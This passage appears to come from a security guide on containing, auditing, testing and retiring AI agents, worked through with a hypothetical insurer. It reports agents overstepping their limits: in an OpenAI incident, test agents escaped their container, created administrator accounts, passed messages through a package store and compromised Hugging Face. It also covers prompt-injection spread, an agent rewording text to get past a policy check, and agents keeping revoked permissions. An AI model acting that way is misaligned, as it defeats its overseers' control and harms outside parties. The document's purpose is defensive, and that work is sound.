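| Hostile prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3%, 31.7% | 41.7%, 68.3% |
| Hostile prompts, general knowledge | 41.0%, 17.5% | 60.0%, 81.7% |
| Hostile prompts, school mathematics | 18.0%, 6.7% | 81.7%, 93.3% |
| Attacks through tools | 67.5%, 13.1% | 33.3%, 88.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3%, 18.0% | 63.3%, 83.3% |

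The defence improved results in every row, but nearly a third of the agents still went wrong on the common-sense questions. All of these groups were under attack, so the figures don't measure the harm the defence could do when there is no attack and it cuts off an honest agent by mistake.

The layout of the network also affects how far an attack can spread. Each of the insurer's teams is a star, with the lead at the centre and no links between the workers. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a test in which an attack travelled from an outer agent to the centre of a star. The defence misjudged which agent the attacker had compromised, but the attack went no further because the outer agents had no links to one another. In an irregular network, a wrong answer could still spread by another path after the same kind of mistake. However, a compromised centre can reach every agent in a star. The insurer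 should therefore run its team leads on its most resistant model and keep them from reading outside mail.

A good layout can fail against an attacker who plans for it. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), two existing attacks succeeded against single agents up to 76.7% of the time but couldn't make a group of agents do anything harmful, such as deleting files. The hostile instructions reached the agent that browsed the web but went no further. The researchers then designed an attack for the group's layout, disguising its instructions as a normal part of the work so that the agents would pass them along.

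### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI had to apply most of these measures quickly. On 20 July it required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine and at first denied all outbound connections. It also blocked access to the package store and later removed the store from that environment.

The design OpenAI published in August assumes that an attacker may compromise any workload, service or machine. High-risk code runs in a virtual machine. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster have independent network controls, so an agent that defeats the sandbox's controls still has to defeat the cluster's. Further controls are meant to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. OpenAI is also hardening or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach, so that none of them offers an easier way out.

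The August report is less clear about how much of this is finished. It lists the measures under "Changes made" but describes some as still in progress. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published earlier that month, gives more detail about what remained to be done.

| Measure | Reported as done | Reported as planned or in progress in August |
|---|---|---|
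| Virtual-machine sandboxes | Required in the affected environment since 20 July | Moving many paused workloads to environments that meet the new standard |
| Two network layers | In place for high-risk and untrusted code | Narrowing outbound access across all research clusters |
| Shared services | Package store and other potentially vulnerable services removed | Isolating, restricting or replacing the services still in reach |

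In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that, as a further step, frontier models no longer have internet access during training, which Campbell (2026) also reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models train in offline environments isolated from the live internet, other sandboxes and OpenAI's own infrastructure, and practise browsing on an offline copy of the web.

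These changes interrupted OpenAI's work. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. After the agent reached the outside chatbot in September, OpenAI suspended tool use by its strongest model for another 11 days, according to 虎嗅网.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months and may have the same motives. Her warning applies most directly to a developer that tests its strongest models with their safeguards off. The insurer's agents do easier work on released models and are less likely to try to break out, so the same isolation should hold for longer there. It will still need regular patching, since the agents that escaped their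 container on 19 July used a flaw that was already public.

### The insurer's layout before and after

Before separation, the insurer's messages follow a tree, but the shared stores connect everyone.

```
BEFORE
  orchestrator --- 9 team leads --- 290 workers
        |               |                |
        +---------------+----------------+
                        |
      shared templates, claim files and memory
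             (all 300 read and write)
                        |
                    internet

AFTER
  orchestrator --- 9 team leads --- 290 workers

|
                              one folder per claim
                             (its four workers only)

  templates and packages:  read only
  internet:                messaging service only
```

In the first layout, the agents in any of the 44,850 pairs can influence each other directly. In the second, only the 299 links of the tree and the links between workers on the same claim remain. If four workers share each claim, seven teams of 32 and two teams of 33 can work on 72 claims at once, with two workers left over on claims of their own. Four workers form six pairs, so the folders add 432 paths. The total is 731, less than 2% of the original number.

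This count holds only if workers start each task with an empty memory. A worker handles 20 tasks a day with different colleagues, and if it keeps its notes, it can carry hostile text from one claim to the next. In time, every worker could then affect every other worker in its team, which would raise the total to 4,827 paths.

The tree also connects all 300 agents through a few handovers. The insurer can limit what spreads through it by making workers report upward only in fixed formats. Team leads can still give instructions in ordinary language, because they would no longer read text written by outsiders. An instruction hidden in one invoice could then spread to at most the four workers on that claim, although the attacker could still file more claims.

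Separation makes some useful work harder. If a plumber sends the same invoice on two claims, no worker agent will see both copies. A conventional program with read-only access to all the folders can compare invoice numbers and report matches to a person in the fraud department, without opening a new path between the agents.

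## Recording access and testing whether the limits hold

The insurer's permissions, tokens and separate folders may not work as designed. A guard may be missing from one connection, or a worker may have a credential that somebody forgot to remove. To find such faults, the insurer needs to record what its agents do and test what else they could do.

### What each record contains

Suppose worker 58 has been hijacked and tries to send $4,900 abroad on claim 4471, and the guard blocks the request. The record of that request needs seven fields, plus the time and a task number that links it to related records.

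| Field | Entry for this request | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Worker 58, started at 08:02 on Monday | Which payment preparer sent the request |
| Agent version | Version 14 of the model, prompt and tool list | Which other agents may have the same fault |
| Delegation chain | Adjuster, team lead, worker 58 | Whose authority the worker was using |
| Credential identifier | The token's number | Which token to cancel |
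| Arguments | Claim 4471, $4,900, the foreign account | What the worker asked for |
| Decision | Refused under the payee rule, policy version 3 | Whether the guard applied the right rule |
| Result | No draft created | Whether anything changed |

The record should contain the token's number but never the token itself, because logs can leak.

*AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), a draft standard, lists the minimum contents of an audit record, including the agent's identifier, the person it acts for and the authorization decision. An IETF working group has since adopted a later version. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the minimum fields in that version include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. A log that met only this minimum would show that worker 58 requested a payment but not who would receive it.

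*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. It describes a log that names the agent that called an outside service but not the agent that assigned the work. Logs also need to include refusals and retries. In another of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent was evading the check.

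Access records need separate evidence of approval. Zhao describes an email whose only approval was a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, with no matching grant on the authorization server. Even a genuine approval doesn't prove that anyone thought about the request. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts.

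The insurer's 600,000 daily records would take up 1.2 gigabytes at 2 kilobytes each. Saving everything the model had read before each call would take about 60 gigabytes a day at 100 kilobytes per call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that long, repetitive logs make useful information harder to find. The insurer could save the short record for every call and the full input only for payments and refusals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also recommends removing sensitive details, so the record of a medical report could give the document's number instead of its contents.

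### Keeping the records outside the agent's reach

A hijacked agent that can write to its own log can delete the evidence. The Directorate and its partners therefore advise giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log entries.

Agent software can also lose events without any attack. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several agent programs' own records with a separate ledger of the messages between program and model. SWE-agent, a widely used program, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, SWE-agent refused them and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of its records looked complete but had gaps of this kind.

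Sealing the log cryptographically doesn't solve this. In a hash chain, each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so if someone edits an entry later, the codes no longer match. Dai and colleagues made a program write false records as it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times, because verification checks only whether the record has changed since the program wrote it. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

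Having a model review the logs is a poor substitute for keeping a separate record. One model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while another flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of clean ones. Comparing records with the outside ledger worked much better, exposing 64 of 66 alterations in the strictest test with no false alarms on 84 clean records.

At the insurer, the guard can record each request and decision, and the payments service can separately record each draft it creates. If the guard's log shows 1,450 permitted drafts and the service's log shows 1,452, either two drafts bypassed the guard or its log lost two entries. Neither log would show the discrepancy by itself. Both would still miss a payment made through a route that neither component monitors.

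The guard should save its record before it lets a request through. *Bounded Agents* (2026) requires this for every action, so that nothing can happen without a record. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking and recording an action in advance. At 2,000 calls a day, that would delay each of the insurer's agents by a total of about 17 seconds a day. More seriously, all 300 agents would have to stop if the log store failed.

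### Six hundred false alarms a day

The insurer will want software to pick out suspicious records from the 600,000 created each day. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent calls, it produces 600 false alarms a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take 50 hours. Suppose attackers also cause ten bad calls a day and the detector catches nine. Staff would find nine real cases among 609 alerts, or about one in 68, and would probably stop looking carefully.

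Grouping alerts by task, so that a person reviews each task only once, may save little work. The 290 workers make 580,000 of the calls, or 100 for each of their 5,800 tasks. If false alarms are independent, about 9.5% of tasks (1 − 0.999^100) will have at least one, leaving staff with about 550 tasks to review. Grouping works much better if false alarms cluster. If each unusual claim set off ten of them, staff would have only 58 tasks to review. The insurer could also ignore tasks with a single alarm, which would leave about 27 a day if the alarms were independent. But it would miss any attack that needs only one suspicious call, such as a fraudulent payment.

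Refused requests are usually better evidence than a detector's estimates, because the guard has applied a definite rule. The Directorate and its partners recommend prioritizing cases in which a guardrail was triggered or a human reviewer denied an action. If the insurer's guards refuse one call in 10,000, staff have 60 refusals a day to review, or fewer if repeated attempts by a stuck agent are grouped together. Some refusals will have innocent causes, such as an agent trying a more powerful tool because the usual one is down. An attacker who stays within the agent's grant, like the policyholder who inflated a $1,840 claim to $4,900, causes no refusals.

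The insurer can also plant decoy credentials, which look real but open nothing. *PHANTOM* (2026) explains that these produce unusually reliable alerts because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. The insurer could leave a false payments key in an old log file and have the payments service raise an alert whenever anyone presents it.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)*, a June 2026 paper, gives a formula for the chance of catching an intruder who picks one credential at random. With m real credentials, k decoys and a probability β that the detector misses a leaked decoy, the chance is

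k/(m + k) × (1 − β).

If a worker has four real credentials and four decoys, and β is 10%, the chance is 45%. With 12 decoys, it rises to 68%. If a broker keeps the real credentials, the worker has none, so m is zero and one decoy gives a 90% chance.

The formula stops working if the intruder can tell which credentials are real. A hijacked worker may know this from its configuration, which names the key for each service. Badly made decoys are also easier to spot. *PHANTOM* estimates that scanning tools would flag 39% of decoys made from templates, compared with 13% of decoys that imitate an organisation's own credentials. No decoy can detect an agent that misuses only its own access.

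Whoever receives these alerts needs the authority to stop an agent and clear instructions on when to do so. An alert achieves little if the run continues, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026.

### Testing an agent as if an attacker controlled it

To find out what a hijacked agent could reach, the insurer can assume that an attacker already controls the agent and replace its model with an ordinary script that sends whatever requests the tester chooses. The tester then doesn't need to find a prompt injection that works. The insurer should test first on a copy of its system that contains only invented customers, then repeat the harmless tests on the live system.

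Worker 58's token permits one draft of up to $1,840 to an approved plumber on claim 4471. To test whether that limit holds, the tester would:

1. Collect every credential the worker can read, including those in files and settings, and note any that a broker adds to its requests.
2. List everything those credentials reach, by querying the services instead of reading the written policy.
3. Send requests outside the task, such as a draft on another claim, to another payee or for a larger amount. Send the permitted draft as well, because a guard that refuses everything would otherwise pass.
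4. Copy the token to another machine and try to use it there, both before and after it expires.
5. Cancel the worker's access while the script repeats a harmless request every second, and time how long the requests keep succeeding.

Every refusal should also appear in the guard's log with all seven fields.

A stolen token worked against Dantuluri and Sundi's broker when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. So the tester should check whether an intruder could copy the worker's private key along with its token.

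The insurer should run the first two steps on all 300 agents, which a script can do. Checking a sample is less safe. If 15 agents had extra permissions, a random sample of 30 would miss all 15 about 20% of the time.

### What an agent did and what it could have done

An agent can pass every test of its behaviour and still have too much access. Zhou and Zhang note that a normal run can leave excess permissions unused, so they recommend measuring which unauthorized effects remain possible as well as what the agent did. Tu and Tu separate what an agent attempted from what its environment allowed. In their tests, a blocked command does no damage but still counts as an attempt to gain unjustified access.

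Suppose an evaluator sends 100 hostile invoices to each of two payment preparers. The first has a credential for all 50,000 open claims and resists every attack. The second has a credential for a single claim and falls for five attacks. A benchmark that counts only successful attacks would rank the first agent higher. But zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and at that rate each attack would expose an average of 1,500 claims. The second agent, at its observed rate of 5%, would expose an average of 0.05.

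*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, from March 2026, uses attack success as its main measure. Across four models, attacks succeeded an average of 91% of the time against one type of agent and 79% against another type that planned before acting. These rates show how easily attackers could manipulate the models, but an agent that resisted an attack might have had as much excess access as one that didn't.

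### What current benchmarks measure

Several newer benchmarks test for excess access even when there is no attacker. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave agents six tools for each of 544 tasks. Any of the six could do the task, but three had more privileges than necessary. Six of the 11 models used one of those three before trying all the less privileged tools in more than 30% of tasks. This rate ranged from under 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 65% for the small model Qwen3-8B. Models did this more often when tools failed temporarily. GPT-5.2 chose an overprivileged tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but chose one in another 35 after trying two of the less privileged tools.

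Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models. Labelling each tool with its privileges reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, although on most models it mainly delayed the switch to those tools. With an added instruction to use the least privilege, the best configuration finished 51.1% of tasks without a risky tool, up from 18.8%. Labels are easy to add and worth including, but the insurer would do better to remove powerful tools that a worker doesn't need.

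Training can help more. Tu and Tu trained a small model to avoid unnecessary access, and the share of test runs it completed safely rose from 64% to 98%. But they chose the best of three training runs, and the other two reached only about 86% on a smaller test. Tu and Tu present training as an addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell permitted requests from forbidden ones. It uses 135 pairs of requests that are identical except for one detail, such as whether a verified colleague or an unverified outsider wrote the document that asks for the action. A model passes a pair only if it acts on the permitted request and not the forbidden one, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

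When ten models received no information about authorship or permissions, as in the four agent programs that the researchers examined, they passed 5.8% of pairs, no more than chance variation would produce. With that information, they passed 49%. Even if a guard outside the model blocked every forbidden call, the pass rate would rise only to 63%, because the models also failed to carry out 37% of permitted requests. At the insurer, such a guard could stop forbidden payments but couldn't make an overcautious worker pay a valid claim. The tests ran in April and May 2026, so newer models may do better.

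Permissions can also change while an agent is working. *CoSec* (2026) classified 795 failures that followed such a change. In 29.9% of them, the agent continued earlier work that the new rules no longer allowed, and in 19.4% it kept using a permission it had lost. In most of the rest, it treated a new permission as covering everything, or trusted restricted content because the source was familiar.

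All of these tests depend on someone judging how much access a task needs. *OverAct* (2026), which measures how often agents take more access than a task authorises, acknowledges that its strict standard may count some helpful actions as excessive. It also treats all personal data alike, so looking unnecessarily at someone's bank details counts the same as looking at their preferences.

*CatchBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring what an agent could do, because part of it scores methods for finding excess permissions in an agent's configuration before the agent runs. Scores range from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower them. Zhao reran this part on 1,187 configurations. A set of rules based on industry guidance scored 0.654, while flagging every permission scored 0.601. An insurer that buys such a scanner should ask how much it improves on flagging everything. For one source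 of configurations, *CatchBench* counts a permission as excessive if the agent declared it but didn't use it. The insurer should be careful with that shortcut, because a worker may need some permissions only once a month.

### Five measures for the insurer

The insurer can repeat the following checks monthly and after any change to its agents. The pass conditions suit its claims work, and another organisation might reasonably set different ones.

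| Measure | How to check it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents with an owner | Compare the register with the agents actually running | 100%, with no unregistered agents |
| Credentials per agent | Step 1 of the test | One for each service the agent's role requires, none shared |
| Longest token lifetime | The token server's settings, including refresh tokens | 15 minutes for workers, 2 hours for team leads |
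| Reach per agent | Steps 2 and 3 | Nothing outside the current task |
| Time to revoke | Step 5, at the slowest service | Under 1 minute |

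## Retiring an agent when a vulnerability is found

When a test fails or an attack succeeds, the insurer must find where the flaw lies, because that determines how many agents must stop. Suppose worker 58, a payment preparer, reads an invoice and then tries to pay a stranger. If the cause is a hostile note in that worker's own memory, stopping one agent is enough, but if the cause is a weakness in the model, nearly every agent may share it.

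| Where the flaw lies | Agents affected | Number at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | That copy | 1 |
| Shared memory or files | Every agent that has read them | 4, if each claim has its own folder |
| Instructions | Every copy with the same instructions | About 72 payment preparers |
| A tool | Every agent that can call it | About 72 for the messaging tool |
| The framework | Every agent built with it | 300 |
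| The model | Every agent that runs on it | 290, if the orchestrator and team leads use another model |

(The insurer makes 1,450 payments a day and each worker does 20 tasks, so payments occupy about 72 workers.)

To find the cause, the insurer can set up a fresh copy of worker 58, with an empty memory, in a test system and give it the same invoice. If the fresh copy also tries to pay the stranger, the flaw is in something the copies share. The insurer can then change the instructions, the tools and the model one at a time until the behaviour stops. Each version needs several runs, because a vulnerable agent can pass a single run by chance. If the attack works half the time, the agent will pass five runs in a row only 3% of the time.

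These tests could take hours, and payments shouldn't continue in the meantime. The insurer can set the guard to refuse drafts from all 72 payment preparers while other work carries on. An hour's pause would hold up about 60 payments, a delay worth accepting if the flaw is in the shared instructions. It therefore makes sense to stop the widest group that might be affected and release agents as they pass the tests.

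The insurer also needs to know whether anyone has used the flaw. If nobody has, the agent's memory and credentials are still trustworthy, and fixing the faulty part may be enough. If an attacker has controlled the agent, everything the agent could write to is suspect.

### Restricting, patching, replacing and retiring

The quickest response is to take away the permission that makes the flaw dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that do this automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Restriction works well when the agent can still do something useful without the permission and a guard outside the agent enforces the limit. It fails if the agent can take over the guard, as OpenAI's agents did with the package store. Automatic rules also let outsiders disrupt the insurer, because anyone can file a claim designed to trigger one. A rule that pauses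 one worker is therefore safer to automate than a rule that pauses all 72.

Patching fixes the faulty part and leaves the agent in place. It is the best choice when a tested fix exists and there is no sign that anyone has used the flaw. Tools and frameworks are ordinary software, so their makers can often patch them. Models are harder to patch because the insurer can't retrain a model it rents. Adding a warning to the model's instructions makes attacks less likely but doesn't rule them out. The agencies also advise keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can go back to one that behaved well. This only helps if a recent change introduced the flaw, since a newly found flaw may be in every version the insurer has kept.

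Replacing an agent means starting a new copy from a clean version under a new identity. This suits an agent whose design is sound but whose running copy may be compromised, such as a worker with a malicious note in its memory.

Retirement is permanent. It is the right choice when no fix is available and the agent can't do its job without the access that makes the flaw dangerous. It also makes sense when nobody owns the agent or a conventional program could do the same work.

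The decision to retire an agent after a successful prompt injection should depend on what an attacker could reach through it. A worker limited to one claim and $1,840 may be worth keeping despite a known weakness, but the same weakness would justify retiring a worker that can open every customer's medical file. A successful injection alone isn't enough reason, because even the most resistant models fail occasionally, and an insurer that retired every agent after its first failure would eventually have none.

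### The steps in order

Suppose the insurer decides to withdraw version 14 of its payment preparers. It should:

1. Stop new copies from starting, by removing version 14 from the list of agents that may run.
2. Revoke the workers' credentials and every token issued from them.
3. Halt running work, including queued messages and payments.
4. Preserve evidence by copying the workers' memories, files and logs.
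5. Quarantine any memory or files the workers could change, so that no other agent reads them.
6. Find dependent agents, including those that received authority from these workers or used their results.
7. Start replacements with new identities and empty memories.
8. Retest the replacements with the original attack and with the tests for excess access.
9. Readmit them gradually, starting with a few claims.

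Preventing new copies comes first because many systems automatically restart a program that stops. If the insurer halted worker 58 while version 14 was still on the list, the system might start another copy within seconds and give it fresh credentials.

Operators revoke a vulnerable agent's tokens before halting it because services enforce the revocation whatever the agent is doing. Halting dozens of programs on several machines can take minutes, and a hijacked agent may ignore a message telling it to stop. Revoking the tokens derived from the agent's own matters most when the agent is a team lead, because its workers hold such tokens. Token exchange doesn't automatically revoke them when the lead's token is revoked, so the token server has to record which token each new one came from.

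Some work can take effect after an agent has stopped. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can survive after an agent loses access to its source, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the insurer halts worker 58 just after it has sent a payment request, nobody may know whether the payment went through, and a replacement that tries again could pay the plumber twice. The payments service prevents this by allowing only one draft per invoice. Letters to customers have no such rule, so staff should check the queue by hand.

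Shutting down a program erases its working memory, so the insurer should first pause each worker and copy its state. The delegation chain shows who assigned the work but not who later read a file the worker changed. To find all the dependent agents, the insurer also needs a log of who opened each file.

The Directorate and its partners advise organisations to test these procedures before they need them. The insurer could withdraw one healthy payment preparer on a quiet day and measure how long each step takes.

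### How many calls get through

Agents can keep making calls until a revocation takes effect. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a simple estimate of how many:

v × (TTL + δ)

Here v is the rate of calls, TTL ("time to live") is the token's lifetime and δ is the time the revocation takes to spread. The insurer's 300 agents make 600,000 calls a day. If the services check tokens only for expiry, the token's lifetime accounts for nearly all the delay. If they check every call against a list of cancelled tokens, the delay depends only on how long the list takes to update.

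| How services check tokens | Longest delay | Further calls | Further payment drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour tokens, checked only for expiry | 24 hours | About 600,000 | 1,450 |
| 15-minute tokens, checked only for expiry | 15 minutes | 6,250 | 15 |
| Every call checked against a list updated within 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 208 | Fewer than 1 |

The first two rows are worst cases in which every token was new when the insurer revoked it. If the tokens' ages were evenly spread, about half as many calls would get through. However, the insurer gives its team leads two-hour tokens. If the orchestrator has one too, the 15-minute figure rises from 6,250 to about 7,700, and the ten agents with two-hour tokens account for more than a fifth of that total.

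Looking up tokens on a list takes little computing power, since the insurer needs only about seven lookups a second and each service can keep its own copy. But every service then depends on receiving updates and needs a rule for when they stop arriving. If the services refuse all calls, a failure of the list stops all 300 agents. If they accept calls, an attacker who blocks the updates can use a cancelled token until it expires. The insurer could compromise by refusing payments and allowing reads. Some outside services won't be able to check the list at all.

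The list works best with 15-minute tokens. Their quick expiry limits the damage if the list fails, and it keeps the list short because the insurer can drop each entry once its token expires.

However, people may cause a much longer delay than the tokens. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The insurer's agents would make 12,500 calls in that time, 60 times as many as during a 30-second list update. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the test more than five and a half hours after the first alert. The insurer's agents would make about 139,000 calls in that time. If its staff usually take an hour to decide, the insurer would gain more from automatic restrictions on payments than from faster list updates. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds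 to an alert.

### Keeping a shared agent running

Revoking everything that came from a vulnerable agent can stop healthy agents too. Suppose the household and motor team leads both send letters to one translation worker, which asks a glossary agent about technical terms. If the insurer retires the household lead and cancels every agent further down the chain, it stops the translation worker and the glossary agent, although the motor lead is still entitled to use them.

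VERA avoids this by cancelling individual grants instead of whole agents. It treats the grants as arrows in a graph that starts from trusted sources of authority, called roots. An agent may work as long as at least one unbroken path of valid grants leads to it from a root. Let G be the graph and reach(G) the set of agents that such paths reach. If the insurer cancels grant e, the agents that lose their authority are

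reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where the backslash means "except for". A program finds them by tracing the graph twice, once with the grant and once without it. The path through the motor lead is still there, so the translation worker and the glossary agent keep running.

Revocation can also stop too few agents. Suppose the household lead had authorised a booking agent, which had authorised a drying company's scheduling agent. A system that checks only the insurer's own records would stop the booking agent but miss the scheduling agent. VERA's rule covers both agents, provided the drying company receives the signed revocation.

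Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. They selected 320 cases in which cancelling a grant left a shared agent with another valid path. VERA kept the agent running in all 320, while cancelling everything down the chain stopped it in all 320. They also replayed 1,960 cancellations, including 880 where authority crossed into another organisation. Revocation limited to one organisation's records missed agents in all 880.

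These perfect scores follow almost directly from the definitions, so they mainly show that the program works. The researchers also chose the workflows themselves. Sharing seems to be common, which is a more informative result. In 31 of 47 workflow graphs taken from public LangGraph applications, at least one step had more than one path leading to it.

The insurer has to check simultaneous cancellations together. If it retires both leads and its software checks each cancellation separately, the translation worker will seem to have another path each time, so it will keep running without a valid grant. In the researchers' random graphs, checking two to four cancellations separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. This mistake is most likely in an emergency, when an organisation cancels many grants at once.

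VERA determines which agents should lose authority, but it doesn't distribute that decision, and its rule doesn't fit agents that need approval from two parents at once. An agent with a valid grant may also still be compromised. If an attacker controlled the household lead, the translation worker may have stored hostile text from it, so the insurer should pause the worker and inspect its memory before letting it work for the motor lead again. If the household lead was only out of date, the translation worker can keep running.

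### Why a replacement can inherit the flaw

A new agent often has the same model, instructions and tools as the one it replaces, so the old attack has a good chance of working again. Repeated attacks often succeeded in Dziemian and colleagues' tests. The replacement may also inherit a poisoned memory, like the saved instructions that survived restarts in *AgentWorm*. This could happen if the insurer copies worker 58's notes to save time.

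Changing the model helps, but the new model may have learned from the old one. OpenAI found that agents had used improvised communication channels in rare cases during training, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. A model trained further from the same starting point, or on the old model's outputs, could keep that behaviour. The problem can also remain in the agents' environment, as with the signing key that earlier agents left in OpenAI's package store.

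The retest therefore needs enough attempts to detect an inherited flaw. If the attack worked on the old agent half the time, the insurer needs 7 attempts to give an equally vulnerable replacement less than a 1% chance of passing them all. It needs 90 if the attack worked 5% of the time, and about 2,300 if it worked 0.2% of the time. A script can run thousands of attempts on a test system, so even 2,300 is feasible. Some attempts should use different wording, because a patch may block only the original sentence.

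When the replacement returns to service, a person could release all of its payments during the first week. If the replacement fails, the insurer will have to stop only a few agents.

### OpenAI's response from 20 July 2026

OpenAI had to remove its agents' access as well as the models behind them. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six pods (groups of containers) that agents had created, disabled 311 package-store repositories that had carried messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts agents had made. They also blocked two of the routes agents had used to gain control. One agent had created an administrator account at 16:48 UTC on 19 July. Responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the test.

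Deleting accounts would not have been enough while the agents had the stolen signing key. OpenAI also began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, along with its database and storage. It blocked the ExploitGym test from starting anywhere and removed the test from the list of available evaluations.

Preserving evidence helped identify the victim. The agents had stored files in an account on an outside service, and OpenAI kept copies as it removed the files from public view. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, so the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted the files without keeping copies, finding the connection might have taken longer.

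Withdrawing the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every workload using the family of research models had stopped, and it had locked the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. But on 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint (a version saved during training) from the family, which had been receiving little traffic.

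OpenAI doesn't explain why it missed the checkpoint, but a search for busy workloads could easily have missed it. Comparing a complete register of the family's checkpoints and derivatives with everything still running would probably have revealed it earlier. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and stop evaluations by workload, agent or task, which should help if every workload is labelled correctly.

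OpenAI kept the models but moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them. Investigators can study a withdrawn model to learn what went wrong, but somebody could also steal it or restart it, so it still needs an owner and access controls.

### Hugging Face's recovery

The agents weren't Hugging Face's own, so it had no model to withdraw and recovered by removing their access. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials it knew were affected, and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. This precaution is sensible after an intruder has read a store of secrets, since the logs may not show everything the intruder took, but it risks breaking any service that still relies on an old key. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to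 replace their own tokens.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out which credentials the agents had touched. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. It first tried commercial models, but their safety systems blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, so none of the credentials in the logs left the company.

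The insurer would have an even stronger reason to keep its logs in-house, because they may contain customers' bank details and medical histories. It should choose a model for this work and test it before an incident.

### Agents that nobody uses

An idle agent can be as easy to miss as OpenAI's low-traffic checkpoint. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180, yet these agents still had their credentials and connections. Of all the agents examined, 19% had non-expiring keys or tokens written into their configurations.

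Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts a program without verifying who sent the request. Those agents would make up roughly one in five of all enabled agents. An attacker who found the address could run an unmonitored agent with all the access it had when it was last useful.

Arrakis is a security vendor that benefits from alarming results, and its customers may differ from other organisations. Some agents run only once a quarter, so 60 days without a run doesn't prove that an agent is abandoned. The 180-day figure is better evidence, because a quarterly agent should have run by then. Even if the true share were half as large, more than a fifth of enabled agents would have access they probably didn't need.

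Arrakis' chief executive, Tal Baron, says idle agents don't get removed because they have no owner. The insurer could suspend any agent that hasn't run for 60 days by cancelling its credentials and disabling its triggers. It would keep the configuration, so the owner of an agent that runs quarterly could restart it in a few minutes. After 180 days, the insurer would retire the agent unless its owner gave a reason to keep it. When the insurer withdraws a vulnerable version, it also needs to search for idle copies, which may not have received the patches that active agents did.

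### Telling suppliers and authorities

If the flaw is in another company's product, the insurer should tell the supplier. OpenAI reported the package store's flaws to JFrog, helped it reproduce them and checked the patches. The report should include the affected version, the conditions in which the flaw appears and the relevant log entries, with customers' details removed. The insurer should restrict the tool while it waits for a fix, and it should not publish a working attack.

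The law may also require a report, though the duties fall mainly on companies that make software or models.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and hardware sold in the EU | 24 hours | Reporting duties apply since 11 September 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | In force since 1 January 2026 |
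| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

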